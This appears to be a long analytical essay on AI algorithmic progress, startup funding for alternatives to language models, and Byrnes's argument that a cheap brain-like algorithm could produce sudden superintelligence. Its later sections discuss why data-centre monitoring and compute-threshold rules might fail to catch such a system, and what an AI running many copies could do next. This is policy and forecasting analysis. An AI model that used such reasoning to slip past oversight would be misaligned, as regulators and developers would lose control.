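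Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, reached a similar view while warning that he had never trained a language model. He thinks the Transformer was a major advance and that all later changes to the core learning algorithm have added perhaps another factor of ten since 2018, or about 30 percent a year. He counts the other improvements separately, including better data, tricks for handling long texts, software that makes better use of particular chips, and new kinds of training such as o1's. As a check, he looked at nanochat, a small open model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019 and nanochat cost $73, roughly a 600-fold drop in seven years. Byrnes suggests this might break down into factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from the learning algorithm, 2.5 from software tuning and 8 from better data.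 He chose these factors to fit the total, so they show only that such a breakdown is possible.

People who know the field better have objected. One commenter listed more than a dozen techniques in recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, including the Muon optimizer, which the commenter thought gave a twofold gain by itself. One of the researchers replied that the study covered only the years to mid-2023. The same commenter noted that DeepMind's Gopher models of 2021 needed about a tenth as much computing power as two public model families of 2023 to reach the same score on a common-sense test, though the published description showed no obvious trick. Byrnes suspects that this advantage, which outsiders could not see, came from better data, since DeepMind had about twenty times as much text from books.

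Amodei says the labs regularly find improvements worth a factor of about 1.2, sometimes 2, and occasionally 10, and he guesses that they amount to a combined factor of about 4 per year. Byrnes thinks Amodei must be counting some hardware gains twice. But Amodei has seen the private results and Byrnes has not, so I would not rely heavily on Byrnes's factor of ten.

Estimates for the years after 2023 differ widely. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) includes later stages of training and finds that the computing power needed to match an existing model fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. A critic replied that this result depends on a few wasteful models, such as Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which any competent successor would beat easily. Without them, the critic expected a factor close to the older estimate of about three.

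On balance, the evidence suggests that progress in pretraining came from a few large ideas and many small ones, and that the gains from the large ideas looked smooth because spending rose smoothly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models the extreme case, in which a better algorithm, even a sudden breakthrough, adds nothing until its owner has enough computing power to exploit it. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that this dependence on computing power could support an argument either for or against a runaway improvement in software, depending on other assumptions.

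Given the large stock of existing chips, a neglected method discovered now might be scaled up quickly, but someone would first have to recognise its value. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some algorithms might do worse than existing ones at small scale and better at large scale. An academic working at small scale who found such an algorithm would have good reason to discard it.

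## What AI investors fund in 2026 and what they leave out

An algorithm that looks poor in small tests needs a backer who will pay for a large one. Such backers are much easier to find in 2026 than when Hinton's group relied on Canadian grants. Startups with no product now raise billion-dollar rounds to try something other than the standard language model. But most of them are pursuing the same few ideas, and many share investors.

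### How the money divides

In June 2026 Radical Ventures, a venture capital firm, published a count of the companies that develop AI models. The frontier labs had raised nearly $400 billion over their lifetimes. More than 40 startups known as neolabs had raised $40 billion in about three years. Of that, $15 billion went to labs pursuing general intelligence, and the rest presumably went to labs that specialise in a field such as biology or robotics. So for every $100 invested in the frontier labs, investors had put less than $4 into startups looking for a different route to general intelligence.

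Radical invests in neolabs and ends its essay by inviting their founders to get in touch, so it has a reason to make the sector look large and promising. Three of the twelve labs it gives as examples are in its own portfolio.

Other trackers support its figure for the frontier labs. CB Insights' *AI of the tiger* (2026) gives amounts that add up to about $86 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI in 2025. Rothschild & Co's *Growth Equity Update* (2026) reports another $240 billion for the same three companies in 2026 up to June, which was 68 percent of all American venture funding. The total is $326 billion in about 18 months, so a lifetime total of nearly $400 billion is plausible.

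The neolab figure is harder to check because there is no agreed definition of a neolab. *A San Francisco AI lab with a couple dozen staff* (Rojas, 2026) reports, without naming a source, that 29 neolabs founded since June 2024 had raised $23 billion. That total is lower than Radical's $40 billion partly because it leaves out older labs. Nvidia alone had backed 48 neolabs by late November, according to the headline of *Sierra Hits a $30B Valuation, Nvidia Backs 48 AI Neolabs* (Dominguez, 2026). I would treat Radical's figure as right to within a factor of two.

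Even the smaller total is large by the standards of earlier breakthroughs. OpenAI and Anthropic had raised $5.3 billion between them by the time ChatGPT came out. The neolabs pursuing general intelligence have raised almost three times as much, although large experiments also cost more now. The money is also recent. By Radical's figures, neolabs raised roughly $26 billion of their total in the last two quarters it covered, and three rounds between October and December 2026 added another $3.2 billion.

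The comparison with $400 billion also makes the alternatives look more neglected than they are, because much of the frontier labs' money pays for chips to run models for customers rather than for research. Four percent may be less than the significant fraction that Christiano expected a rising technology to attract, but it is enough for rivals to notice.

A lab with money may still lack the chips to run its experiments. Neolabs typically spend well over half their money on computing power, and Radical thinks a guaranteed supply of chips for several years is now harder to get than capital. Safe Superintelligence, the lab that OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, sold Nvidia a substantial stake in July 2026. The lab expects the deal to increase its computing power tenfold within a year (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). It still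 has no product and has not published its method.

### What the funded alternatives do differently

Radical sorts the neolabs' ideas into six groups. Most of them change one part of the standard recipe and keep the rest.

**World models** predict the next state of an environment, such as where a cup will be after a robot pushes it, whereas language models predict the next token. Supporters expect models trained on text to reach a limit, and think video and sensor data can take AI past it. World Labs raised $1 billion in February and already offers a product that turns text, images or video into three-dimensional scenes (World Labs, 2026). *Beyond ChatGPT* (IO+, 2026) reports that LeCun's company, AMI Labs, raised about the same amount a few weeks later.

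**Reinforcement learning from experience.** Frontier labs use reinforcement learning too, but they start from a model trained on an enormous amount of human writing. Labs in this group want agents to learn much more from trial and error in simulators, where winning a game or solving an equation provides the feedback. They hope such agents will discover things no person has written down. Ineffable Intelligence, a British lab, has raised at least $1 billion for this in a single round. The approach depends on good simulators, which exist for Go and mathematics but not for running a company.

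**Continual learning.** Developers normally stop adjusting a model's parameters when training ends. A continual learning model would keep adjusting them during use, without letting new lessons overwrite old ones. Adaption Labs raised $50 million in February 2026, Fortune reports. Sara Hooker, who wrote *The Hardware Lottery*, co-founded the company.

Inception Labs, which sells text diffusion models, raised $50 million in November 2025. A standard language model writes one token at a time, so 1,000 tokens take 1,000 consecutive steps. A diffusion model drafts a whole block of tokens at once and then refines it several times. If it spends ten steps on each block of 100 tokens, it can write 1,000 tokens in 100 steps, though each step takes more computation.

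**Energy-based models** give every complete answer a score, called its energy, and search for the answer with the lowest score. For a school timetable, the energy could be the number of clashes, and the model would rearrange the whole timetable until there were none. A language model would write the timetable line by line, so an early line might cause a clash that appears only when it is too late to change that line. Logical Intelligence is one of the labs working on energy-based models.

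A **self-improving AI system** proposes changes to itself, tests them and keeps the ones that work. The changes can be modest. Noeri, founded by two Stanford professors, raised $110 million in November 2026 for software that adjusts a company's instructions, tools and choice of models for each task. A person has to approve every change (Dina, 2026, *Noeri raises $110m from Menlo and Nvidia for self-improving AI*).

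The amounts are very uneven. World Labs raised 20 times as much in one round as Adaption Labs did in the same month. Famous founders can raise more for any idea, and video takes a lot of computing power to process, so the gap need not mean that investors think world models are 20 times as promising.

### Two labs that do not fit the list

Flapping Airplanes, founded in late 2025, raised $1 billion in October 2026 at a valuation of $6 billion, with a couple of dozen staff and no revenue. Radical puts it among the energy-based labs, while Rojas says it aims to train large models with less data. Radical is describing a method and Rojas a goal, so they can both be right, but the difference is a reason not to read too much into the six labels.

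Learning from less data is possible, because a child learns to speak after hearing a tiny fraction of the 30 trillion tokens that Xiaomi used. A lab that matched this efficiency could train good models in fields where data are scarce, and its rivals' huge collections of text would be worth less. The company is also working on a more ordinary project, a single program that keeps a chip busy with several kinds of work at once. Its co-founder Asher Spector has argued that with so much money going into infrastructure, even a 10 percent gain per chip would be very valuable. That is true, but any lab could use such a gain to improve its language models.

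Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, founded Discovery Loop with three colleagues in August 2026. On 2 December, Dean announced in *Our Seed Round* (2026) that the company has raised $1.2 billion and employs 43 people, or about $28 million per employee. It has run more than 5,000 automated "improvement loops", in which AI agents try to improve its models and infrastructure. Dean also wrote that its staff are at least ten times as productive as people elsewhere, but did not explain how the company measured this.

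If agents start from a Transformer and keep only the changes that raise its score, they'll end up with a better Transformer rather than a new paradigm, because they would reject a different learning algorithm whose early versions scored worse. The agents could still help find a new paradigm if somebody told them to explore, because they make it easy to test ideas that few researchers would spend a year on.

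Mirendil, another startup that automates research, says one researcher and a group of AI agents trained a coding model from scratch in three and a half months, with less than $10 million of computing power. According to EconoTimes' *Mirendil Raises $1 Billion to Broaden Access to AI Research Tools* (2026), the model has between 100 billion and 500 billion parameters, and the agents wrote more than 99 percent of the code. At that price, $1 billion would pay for about 100 such models. Automating research may matter more to neglected approaches than any single neolab does, because it lets outsiders hire fewer specialists before trying an idea at a respectable size. However, agents have learned mostly from code for existing methods, so they may be less useful for an unfamiliar one.

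### Whether these are independent bets

A large number of startups makes a surprise more likely only if they can succeed for different reasons. Suppose 40 labs each have a 2 percent chance of a breakthrough. If the chances are independent, at least one lab has a breakthrough 55 percent of the time. If the labs form six groups, and everyone in a group succeeds or fails together, the chance is only 11 percent. If a group did succeed, its six or seven labs would all have the same breakthrough, so none would have much of a lead.

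The real labs are somewhere between these extremes. Many of their founders share a background. Radical found that more than 40 neolab founders had come from Google DeepMind, more than from the other three frontier labs combined. Former DeepMind employees are still founding companies, and 112 of them launched startups of some kind in about a year, according to data in *UK and Europe Land 33% of New Startups Founded by DeepMind Alumni* (Chandler, 2026). Some presumably left because they disagreed with their employer about what to try next, so a shared background does not guarantee shared opinions. Even so, researchers who have spent ten years on deep learning are unlikely to start a company that doesn't use it.

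The same investors appear again and again. The table shows which of three large ones the labs or news reports have named.

| Lab | Nvidia | Google or its parent, Alphabet | Kleiner Perkins |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Labs | Yes | Not named | Not named |
| Flapping Airplanes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mirendil | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Noeri | Yes | Not named | Not named |
| Discovery Loop | Not named | Yes | Yes |

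Nvidia takes part in more neolab funding rounds than any venture capital firm, according to Radical Ventures' *Conversation on The Rise of NeoLabs*. Its shareholdings had reached $99 billion by September 2026, 14 times the total a year earlier. About half was in private companies, and *Nvidia equity investments hit $99bn in two years* (Dina, 2026) notes that many of them buy Nvidia's chips. If a lab spends 60 percent of its money on computing power, a good part of Nvidia's investment in it will come back as sales.

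This gives Nvidia a reason to prefer methods that need a lot of chips, but the preference can't be very strong, because Nvidia backed Flapping Airplanes. Rojas suggests that cheaper training could sell more hardware by bringing in new buyers. Nvidia has much less to gain from a method that runs badly on its chips. A lab with such a method would lose access to the field's most active investor, and probably to its help in securing chips.

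Google's investments in Discovery Loop and Flapping Airplanes mean that if either succeeds, Google's parent company will own part of it. The parent company may also learn of the success early, depending on what information its shares entitle it to. In Radical's middle scenario for a neolab, a large technology company or frontier lab buys it or hires its staff. The new method would then end up with a company that already has data centres, which would make a jump larger but leave an existing leader in charge.

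The labs also share a lot of technology. All six of Radical's groups use neural networks, and nearly all train them in the usual way, by making small adjustments to their parameters. On Scott Alexander's evolutionary tree, they would branch off after deep learning, and several after language models. Noeri's software runs on top of other companies' models, so if language models stopped improving, much of its progress would probably stop too.

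Selling products can also pull a lab back towards the mainstream. Thinking Machines Lab, which raised $2 billion in its first round, passed $100 million a year in revenue by September 2026. One of its products, Tinker, helps customers adapt existing language models. Rojas reports that fewer than 35 percent of neolabs sell anything yet, so most have not faced this pressure.

The neolabs look more like half a dozen bets than 40. Some are betting that text is the wrong data, that models should keep learning, or that writing one token at a time is a mistake. Hardly any are betting that neural networks trained in the usual way are the wrong starting point.

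### What the frontier labs do themselves

No frontier lab publishes how much it spends on alternatives to its main models. Radical's partners think the big labs are unlikely to pursue text diffusion because their existing approach is so productive. Their view fits the replacement effect, but it is too strong for Google DeepMind, which demonstrated a text-diffusion model in May 2025 and has also built a series of world models called Genie.

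The sums spent on unusual methods could be large even if they are a small part of a lab's budget. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research in 2024, and that most of this went to experiments and other work rather than the final training of released models. If 5 percent of the $5 billion had gone to unusual methods, that would have been $250 million, or five times Adaption Labs' whole funding round. The 5 percent is only an illustration, and the true share could be a tenth of that.

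A demonstration also costs far less than a serious attempt. A lab can keep five people on text diffusion for years to make sure it isn't missing anything, and never give them a large training run. The team is still useful, because the lab would have people who understood the method if a startup proved it worked.

### Directions that still get little

Radical has no group for labs that copy the brain's learning algorithm. Public funding for neuroscience is substantial, but most of it has other purposes. The European Union's Human Brain Project spent about €600 million between 2013 and 2023, largely on brain simulation, medicine and shared research tools. An institute led by Columbia University is a closer match because it studies natural and artificial intelligence together. In 2023 the US National Science Foundation announced $20 million for it over five years, a fiftieth of what Flapping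 Airplanes raised in one round.

A budget of $4 million a year would employ 20 researchers at $200,000 each. That is far too few to run a frontier lab, but it could be enough to find a learning algorithm if Byrnes is right that such an algorithm needs little computing power. The low funding is a sign that few people are looking, which makes it less likely that anyone will find the algorithm soon or that several teams will find it at the same time.

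Investors fund new chips, but mostly chips that suit the method everybody already uses. Etched, a company in Radical's portfolio, raised $300 million in 2026 at a valuation of $10.3 billion. Its chips are built for Transformers, and it had $1 billion in orders at the time. These chips make Transformers cheaper, which raises the standard a different method has to meet.

Hardware for other kinds of computing gets less money, though it is not ignored. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has put £42 million into Scaling Compute, a programme to find ways to cut the cost of AI hardware by a factor of a thousand. The largest private investment is probably in Unconventional AI, which raised $475 million in December 2025 to build computers that calculate with the physical behaviour of their circuits, somewhat as brains do. New hardware takes years to build, so neither project is likely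 to surprise the industry.

Symbolic methods, which manipulate explicit facts and rules, dominated AI research for decades before neural networks took over. They have no group on Radical's list either. DARPA, the American military's research agency, launched a programme in 2022 to combine symbolic reasoning with neural networks, a combination Gary Marcus has long recommended. The frontier labs now do a version of this too, by letting language models write programs and use software that checks proofs. So symbolic tools are well funded as long as a language model is using them.

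The case for calling these three directions underfunded is stronger for some than for others. Governments funded symbolic AI for a long time, and it repeatedly failed to handle ordinary language and images, so investors have some evidence for avoiding it. No one has a complete model of the brain's learning algorithm, so none has been tried at a large scale. Research toward one gets little money because success is uncertain and any return would take a long time, and firms tend to invest too little under those conditions.

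Ideas that nobody has named get no investment, and no count of funding can include them. The best protection for them is money that doesn't depend on a plan, such as an ordinary university salary. Neolabs are competing for the researchers who earn those salaries. Radical notes that teams from Stanford, Oxford and other universities now raise money without ever having worked in industry. This helps researchers whose ideas investors already like, but it takes them away from universities, where they could most easily have worked on ideas investors don't like.

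### After the fall in AI shares

Chip companies' shares lost about a quarter of their value over October and November 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St. Private funding for AI research did not visibly fall with them. In October, The Information's *The Party Is Still Going Strong for Private Tech* described an unusually wide gap between worried stock market investors and cheerful private ones. Mirendil announced its $1 billion in mid-November, and Discovery Loop announced its $1.2 billion at the start of December, with more investors wanting to join than it had room for.

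It is too early to conclude that neolabs are safe. Investors usually agree to a large round weeks before the company announces it, so these deals may reflect the mood in early autumn. Venture funds also need to sell their shares eventually. EconoTimes' *Most Unicorn Exit Valuations Were Below Latest Private Financing Valuations* (2026) looked at 15 startups, each once valued at more than $1 billion, that went public or were acquired between July and September. Ten did so at less than their last private valuation. If this continues, investors will have less to put into companies that expect to earn nothing for years.

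The investor David Cahn blames the crash on excessive spending on data centres rather than on disappointing technology. In *Hope Amidst the AI Carnage* (Cahn, 2026), he says AI's abilities are improving faster than the market has noticed. He invests in young AI companies, so he has a financial interest in this view, but the distinction is useful because a neolab can survive a fall in the value of data centres more easily than the company that built them.

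It may even benefit from lower computing costs. In early December, AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups* relayed a report that sellers were offloading surplus servers and chip rents were falling. The head of Luma AI, a company that trains its own video models, called this a "welcome correction" for neolabs. If computing power makes up 60 percent of a lab's costs and rents fall by 30 percent, the lab can do the same research for 18 percent less.

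A longer slump would probably hurt neglected approaches while they were still unproven, because patient investors would be harder to find. Nvidia's support would be especially uncertain, since its wealth depends on the boom. But the owners of existing chips would have to rent them out for whatever they could get, so an outsider whose method had just started to work could scale it up for much less than in 2026.

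## The case for a sudden advance from a paradigm outside the mainstream

Byrnes has made a detailed case that the decisive AI method will come from outside the language-model industry and will cost very little to train. In *Foom & Doom 1* he argues roughly as follows:

1. The human brain uses a powerful learning algorithm that nobody has discovered yet.
2. The algorithm is fairly simple.
3. It needs very little computing power, perhaps one gaming graphics card.
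4. Once a program based on it does anything impressive, 0 to 30 person-years of research will turn it into a superintelligence.
5. So the method could go from seeming irrelevant to superintelligence in two years at most.

Thirty person-years is 15 researchers working for two years. Byrnes says the same stretch takes millions of person-years in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which language models lead to superintelligence. In his own scenario, the takeoff would be sudden even if no AI worked on improving itself.

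The first claim has much better evidence than the others. Byrnes offers his figures for computing power and person-years as guesses based on years of thinking about what the brain computes.

### An algorithm nobody has found

The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, consists of about 100 million similar units, each with roughly six layers of cells. Byrnes thinks it is more or less a single learning algorithm, which starts from random settings and learns to see, talk and reason. There are dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers do. If one were correct and complete, programmers could turn it into a simulation that did everything a cortex does, but the existing simulations are only toy models.

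People invented farming, computers and rockets without any change to the brain's design. They can also learn to operate a new kind of remote-controlled robot with a few hours of practice. Byrnes expects one AI design to learn any job in this way. A language-model developer who wanted an AI to run a restaurant might instead collect the emails of many successful owners, or build a simulated restaurant for it to train in.

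Byrnes thinks such a valuable algorithm could exist without anyone having found it, because simple ideas can be hard to find. He concedes that technologies with huge profit potential rarely have breakthroughs that could have happened many years earlier. But he points out that researchers were confused for decades about how to infer causes from data, until Judea Pearl and others gave them an elegant framework. Byrnes's other example is the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers that was still open when he wrote in June 2025, despite a $1 million prize.

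People have also spent decades and billions of dollars trying to understand the brain. This supports Byrnes's claim that the algorithm could be hard to find, but it also makes it less likely that anyone will find it in a given year.

The industry may already have found most of the cortex's methods. One commenter on the essay cited the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who thinks machine learning has worked out much of how the cortex works. Brain cells cannot adjust their connections in quite the way software does, so researchers might not recognise a familiar algorithm in the brain. The commenter also noted that several rivals to the Transformer, including Mamba and RWKV, match it but do not substantially beat it, which suggests that scale matters more than design.

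This is good evidence about how to arrange a neural network but weak evidence about how to train one, because the rivals all learn as a Transformer does, by making small adjustments to predict the next token. Design has also mattered a great deal before. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer was worth a factor of 352 at the scale of 2023.

### How simple it is, and how cheap to train

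Byrnes thinks the algorithm must be fairly simple because the instructions for building a brain have to fit in the human genome, which holds less than a gigabyte of information in total. Humans also had little time to evolve after their lineage split from that of chimpanzees.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who replied to the essay, doubts that a simple algorithm would be quick to develop. He thinks a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, yet developing them took many years of research.

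Another commenter noted that a genome has plenty of room for 20 innovations. Evolution keeps small steps that help, so each innovation was probably useful by itself. Researchers who had found half of them should have an AI that half works, and that progress would warn everyone else. A third commenter replied that engineers developed the steam engine from cruder machines that all worked, but somebody who copies a modern engine one part at a time may have nothing that runs until the last part is in place.

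The example of the steam engine is a good answer if researchers copy the brain piece by piece. Researchers who reinvented the algorithm without copying the brain would more likely build a series of crude versions, as the steam engineers did.

Byrnes guesses that training a human-level system would take a thousandth of the computing power that developers used for language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so his system would take about 2 × 10²². He thinks researchers would really use at least ten H100s, an Nvidia chip made for data centres, rather than a single gaming card. Each H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best, so the training would take

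2 × 10²² ÷ (10 × 10¹⁵) = 2 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 23 days.

This is close to his own guess of a couple of weeks. If each chip rented for $2 an hour, the bill would be about $11,000.

Another comment put the computation in a human lifetime at about 3 × 10²³ operations, 15 times as many. That would have cost about $200,000 in 2025, and the commenter expected it to cost about $30,000 by 2030. Even if this estimate is a hundred times too low, the 2025 cost would be about $20 million, which a startup could afford. So if the brain is any guide to how much computation a finished algorithm needs, thousands of organisations could afford to train one.

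Greenblatt expects somebody to train a powerful system on a big cluster more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card. He thinks early versions will be much less efficient than the brain, perhaps by a factor of 1,000. On the lifetime estimate, such a version would take 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, 15 times as many as GPT-4.

Byrnes replies that researchers will make the method efficient early on, because nobody would wait a year for a training run if a few months of work could make it much faster. That is convincing for ordinary software improvements, but less so for improvements that require a new idea. A better reply may be that Greenblatt's early version needs a wealthy backer. It would cost about $200 million at 2025 prices, a lot to spend on a method that has not done anything impressive.

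### Why it might look unimpressive until late

Byrnes's estimate of 0 to 30 person-years depends on a difference between two ways of learning. A language model learns mainly by imitating human text. This quickly gives it a great deal of human knowledge, but Byrnes thinks it also limits the model to roughly what humans already know.

A brain-like system would not learn by copying. People who hear a remark they do not understand usually ask what it means rather than learn to repeat it in similar situations. Deaf children in Nicaragua who grew up without a grammatical language created one. Byrnes doubts that a language model would ever produce grammar if its training data contained none.

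A brain-like system would have to work out almost everything for itself, like AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned board games only by playing against itself. For most of its development, it would be worse than a chatbot at nearly everything people pay for. But Byrnes thinks that once it understood the world as well as an adult does, the same learning process would keep improving it with little extra research. Its developers could also give it more neurons, run it faster, and make copies that share what they learn.

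Language models make such a system easier to overlook. If no chatbots existed, a program that could hold a simple conversation would attract investors immediately. Now a new method has to do something that language models cannot, and by November 2026 they could help prove the Riemann hypothesis. Byrnes compares the future method to probabilistic programming, a way of writing programs that reason about uncertainty. Probabilistic programming beats a few benchmarks and has some commercial uses and enthusiastic supporters, but most people in AI ignore it. He thinks the decisive method could be just as obscure shortly before it leads to superintelligence, though it might perhaps be making some money in robotics.

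Christiano would expect somebody to sell the intermediate versions. Byrnes thinks this probably won't happen, because a team that needs few chips doesn't need revenue to pay for them, and its engineers could achieve more by improving the system than by turning it into a product. The team might also have safety or ethical worries about releasing it. But he also thinks tens of thousands of groups could train such a system once the method was known. With that many groups, at least one would probably try to sell an early version. His prediction is more plausible if one small team keeps the method to itself.

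### Whether it would pass quickly through the human range

Greenblatt accepts that imitation gives language models an early boost but doubts that a system without it would quickly surpass human ability. He looked at how DeepMind's self-taught Go programs improved with computing power, measuring their skill in standard deviations of skill among human players. A skilled amateur might be 2 standard deviations above the median player, and he put a strongly superhuman program at about 7.5, so a program would have to gain about 5.5 to get from the first level to the second.

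The Go programs gained about 2 to 4 standard deviations for every tenfold increase in computing power. Greenblatt expects a slower rate of 1.2 for AI systems in general once they match the best humans. The table applies these rates to the whole distance, starting from Byrnes's ten H100s and keeping the training time the same.

| Gain per tenfold increase in computing power | Extra computing power needed | H100s needed |
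|---|---|---|
| 4 standard deviations | 24 times | 240 |
| 2 standard deviations | 560 times | 5,600 |
| 1.2 standard deviations | 38,000 times | 380,000 |

Greenblatt's own estimate for Go is 30 to 300 times. A frontier lab could find that many chips within days, and a well-funded startup could rent them. Only a few companies could find 380,000 chips. An academic might therefore reach human level on a small machine but need somebody else's chips to go much further. Even if Greenblatt is right that the human range is wide, an inventor with a data centre could make the jump very quickly.

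Byrnes cannot think of anything that would make progress on the method smooth. It would have to let the system do impressive work but keep it from becoming superhuman despite hundreds of person-years of research. Researchers stuck on a detail could consult about 100,000 papers on how the brain works, which would suddenly make sense once somebody understood the outline. He added in July 2026 that language models needed a long series of improvements because they depend heavily on data and computing power, and that a brain-like system would not need one.

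Greenblatt suggests that the bottleneck is efficiency. He thinks it would take a long time to get from a version 1,000 times less efficient than the brain to one that matches it, with or without the papers. This seems more likely than a development with no serious obstacles. Byrnes's inability to name the obstacle in advance is only weak evidence that there isn't one, because engineers often fail to foresee what will delay them.

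They also disagree about whether developers could combine the new method with imitation. Greenblatt thinks developers could and would, because the combination would give them a useful product sooner, and the new method would then join the existing trend gradually. Byrnes thinks imitation would get in the way, as it would for a student who automatically repeated whatever the teacher said. He adds that a hybrid no better than a language model would not contradict him, because he counts his 30 person-years only from the point when the new method can do impressive things that language models can't.

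Byrnes compares language models to the Go programs before AlphaGo, and the new paradigm to AlphaGo and its successors. This comparison supports Greenblatt's view more than Byrnes's. The original AlphaGo began by imitating human games and then improved by playing itself, and DeepMind removed the imitation only in a later version. As Greenblatt points out, the comparison also suggests that language models will do a large part of human work before a successor, using enormous computing power, overtakes the best humans in a year or two. That change would be fast but would not come from a small group with a few chips.

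### What this means for rules about large data centres

Many proposals for regulating advanced AI rely on the fact that training it takes a huge data centre, which is hard to hide. Byrnes thinks monitoring large data centres would help only slightly. If tens of thousands of groups around the world could train a superintelligence, governments could know where every large data centre was, and even what code it was running, and still miss a group doing so elsewhere.

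Rules based on the amount of computation have the same weakness. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. By Byrnes's estimate, training a human-level system would take one five-hundredth of that.

Byrnes also sees no realistic way to regulate the research itself, since it consists of people experimenting with toy models and putting the results online. The United States once restricted the export of an encryption algorithm, but the algorithm spread anyway and the restrictions did not hold up in court. Campaigns against language models may help the researchers he worries about most, who can present their work as a more controllable or robust alternative. He thinks most of them sincerely believe that it is.

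If Greenblatt is right that the first versions will need a big cluster, rules about data centres would apply to them, and governments might have a year or more to prepare before the method needed only a few chips. Even if he is wrong and a group could train a system on ten chips, it would need many more to run a million copies. Rules that make large data centres harder to rent anonymously or break into would therefore limit what such an AI could do next, though they would not prevent anyone from training it.

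Byrnes thinks a deliberate slowdown would require excellent secrecy and a developer with a long lead who was willing to use it for testing. Even then, he expects it would gain months rather than years.

### Whether language models get there first

All this matters much less if language models reach superintelligence before anyone works out the brain's algorithm. Byrnes does not think language models will ever reach it, but his essay states this belief without arguing for it.

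Byrnes gave more of his reasons in an interview in early 2026. Humans invented language, mathematics and science over thousands of years with nobody outside to teach them, and he doubts that millions of language models in a sealed box could do the same. Anything a language model discovers after training has to fit into the text it can read at one time. He thinks this works for one new concept, but not for a whole field in which each idea builds on the last.

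The interviewer suggested saving the model's notes and retraining it every few days. Byrnes has argued elsewhere that a model trained on its own conclusions would also learn its mistakes and gradually become more confident and less accurate.

Mathematics has since produced a difficult counterexample to Byrnes's argument. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Anthropic's Claude helped to find runs to 17 million lines, almost certainly far more than the model could read at once. It is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so Claude did not have to keep earlier results in view to rely on them. Checking also removes mistakes before anyone trains a model on the results. Byrnes's argument is stronger in subjects where nothing can check the work this way, such as running a company or judging which research idea is promising.

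He had already changed his mind a little. He no longer says that language models will plateau, because they could keep improving at some things, as chess programs do, and still never match a brain at others. He also admitted that he would probably have been surprised by how much they could do by 2026.

One commenter on Byrnes's essay reasoned that people expect superintelligence soon only because language models have done so well, so if language models cannot get there, it is probably a long way off. Byrnes himself guesses 5 to 25 years. Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026) argues against taking comfort in this kind of reasoning.

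Alexander used Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted for a certain time will probably last about as long again. If the last great advance came T years ago, the chance that a comparable one arrives within the next t years is

t ÷ (T + t).

The Transformer was nine years old, so there is an even chance of an equally important advance within nine years, and a one in four chance within three (3 ÷ [3 + 9]). Alexander dated modern deep learning to 2010, 16 years earlier, so the same calculation gives a one in four chance of something as important within about five years. He thinks the wait could be shorter, because there are far more AI researchers than before and AI systems will soon help them.

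These numbers are rough, since each depends on a single date that Alexander chose. Still, they show that "AI needs a new paradigm" is a poor reason to be confident that nothing will happen before the 2030s. They don't support the idea that the new paradigm will come from a neglected direction. Of the last three advances on Alexander's list, Google published the Transformer, and OpenAI did much of the work on chatbots trained on human feedback and models that reason in steps.

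Alexander, like Byrnes, thinks frontier labs will not risk a new paradigm while language models still improve with scale. That would leave unusual methods to outsiders for now. If scaling stops working, Alexander expects the labs' search for a replacement to take only a few months, which would favour methods that show results quickly. If Byrnes is right that a brain-like method looks poor until it is nearly finished, the labs could try it, see no promising results and abandon it.

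### Whether AI systems will search neglected directions themselves

People neglect some research directions partly because careers are short and failure can damage them. AI systems have no careers to protect, and a company can run thousands of copies at once. If these systems start testing ideas that people have dismissed, fewer directions will stay neglected.

Byrnes expects language models to help find the next paradigm only as useful tools, like search engines. He adds that it would matter little to him if they found it alone, since the world after the discovery would be just as dangerous. But whether they can find it alone affects who finds it and how soon.

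In 2025 he gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that might resist billions of dollars of effort, so work on it is a test of his view. The hypothesis concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, which determine how regularly prime numbers are spread. According to Scientific American, most serious mathematicians would never try to make progress on it because they thought it would waste their time. In the summer of 2026, a team at Anthropic had Claude try. Mathematicians had already proved that at least 41.6 percent of these points lie where Riemann predicted, and Claude raised the figure to 67.2 percent. Anthropic did not expect the techniques to lead to a full proof.

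The full proof came on 20 November. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that expert forecasters had given a 10 percent chance that AI or anyone else would solve another of the seven $1 million Millennium problems by the end of the year. The mathematician Terence Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

In two mathematical results that Claude helped produce, a person decided where to look. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) describes how Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together. Claude did not choose the problem, but it made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Alpöge and Claude also disproved another old conjecture in July, after a mathematician at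 the University of Chicago suggested the problem (*A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, Smithsonian magazine).

The proof also does not yet support Byrnes's idea that a simple answer can stay hidden for a long time. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge tried to write a version people could read, but gave up after it passed 250,000 pages. Alpöge expects mathematicians will be able to simplify the proof a great deal, so it may still contain an elegant idea.

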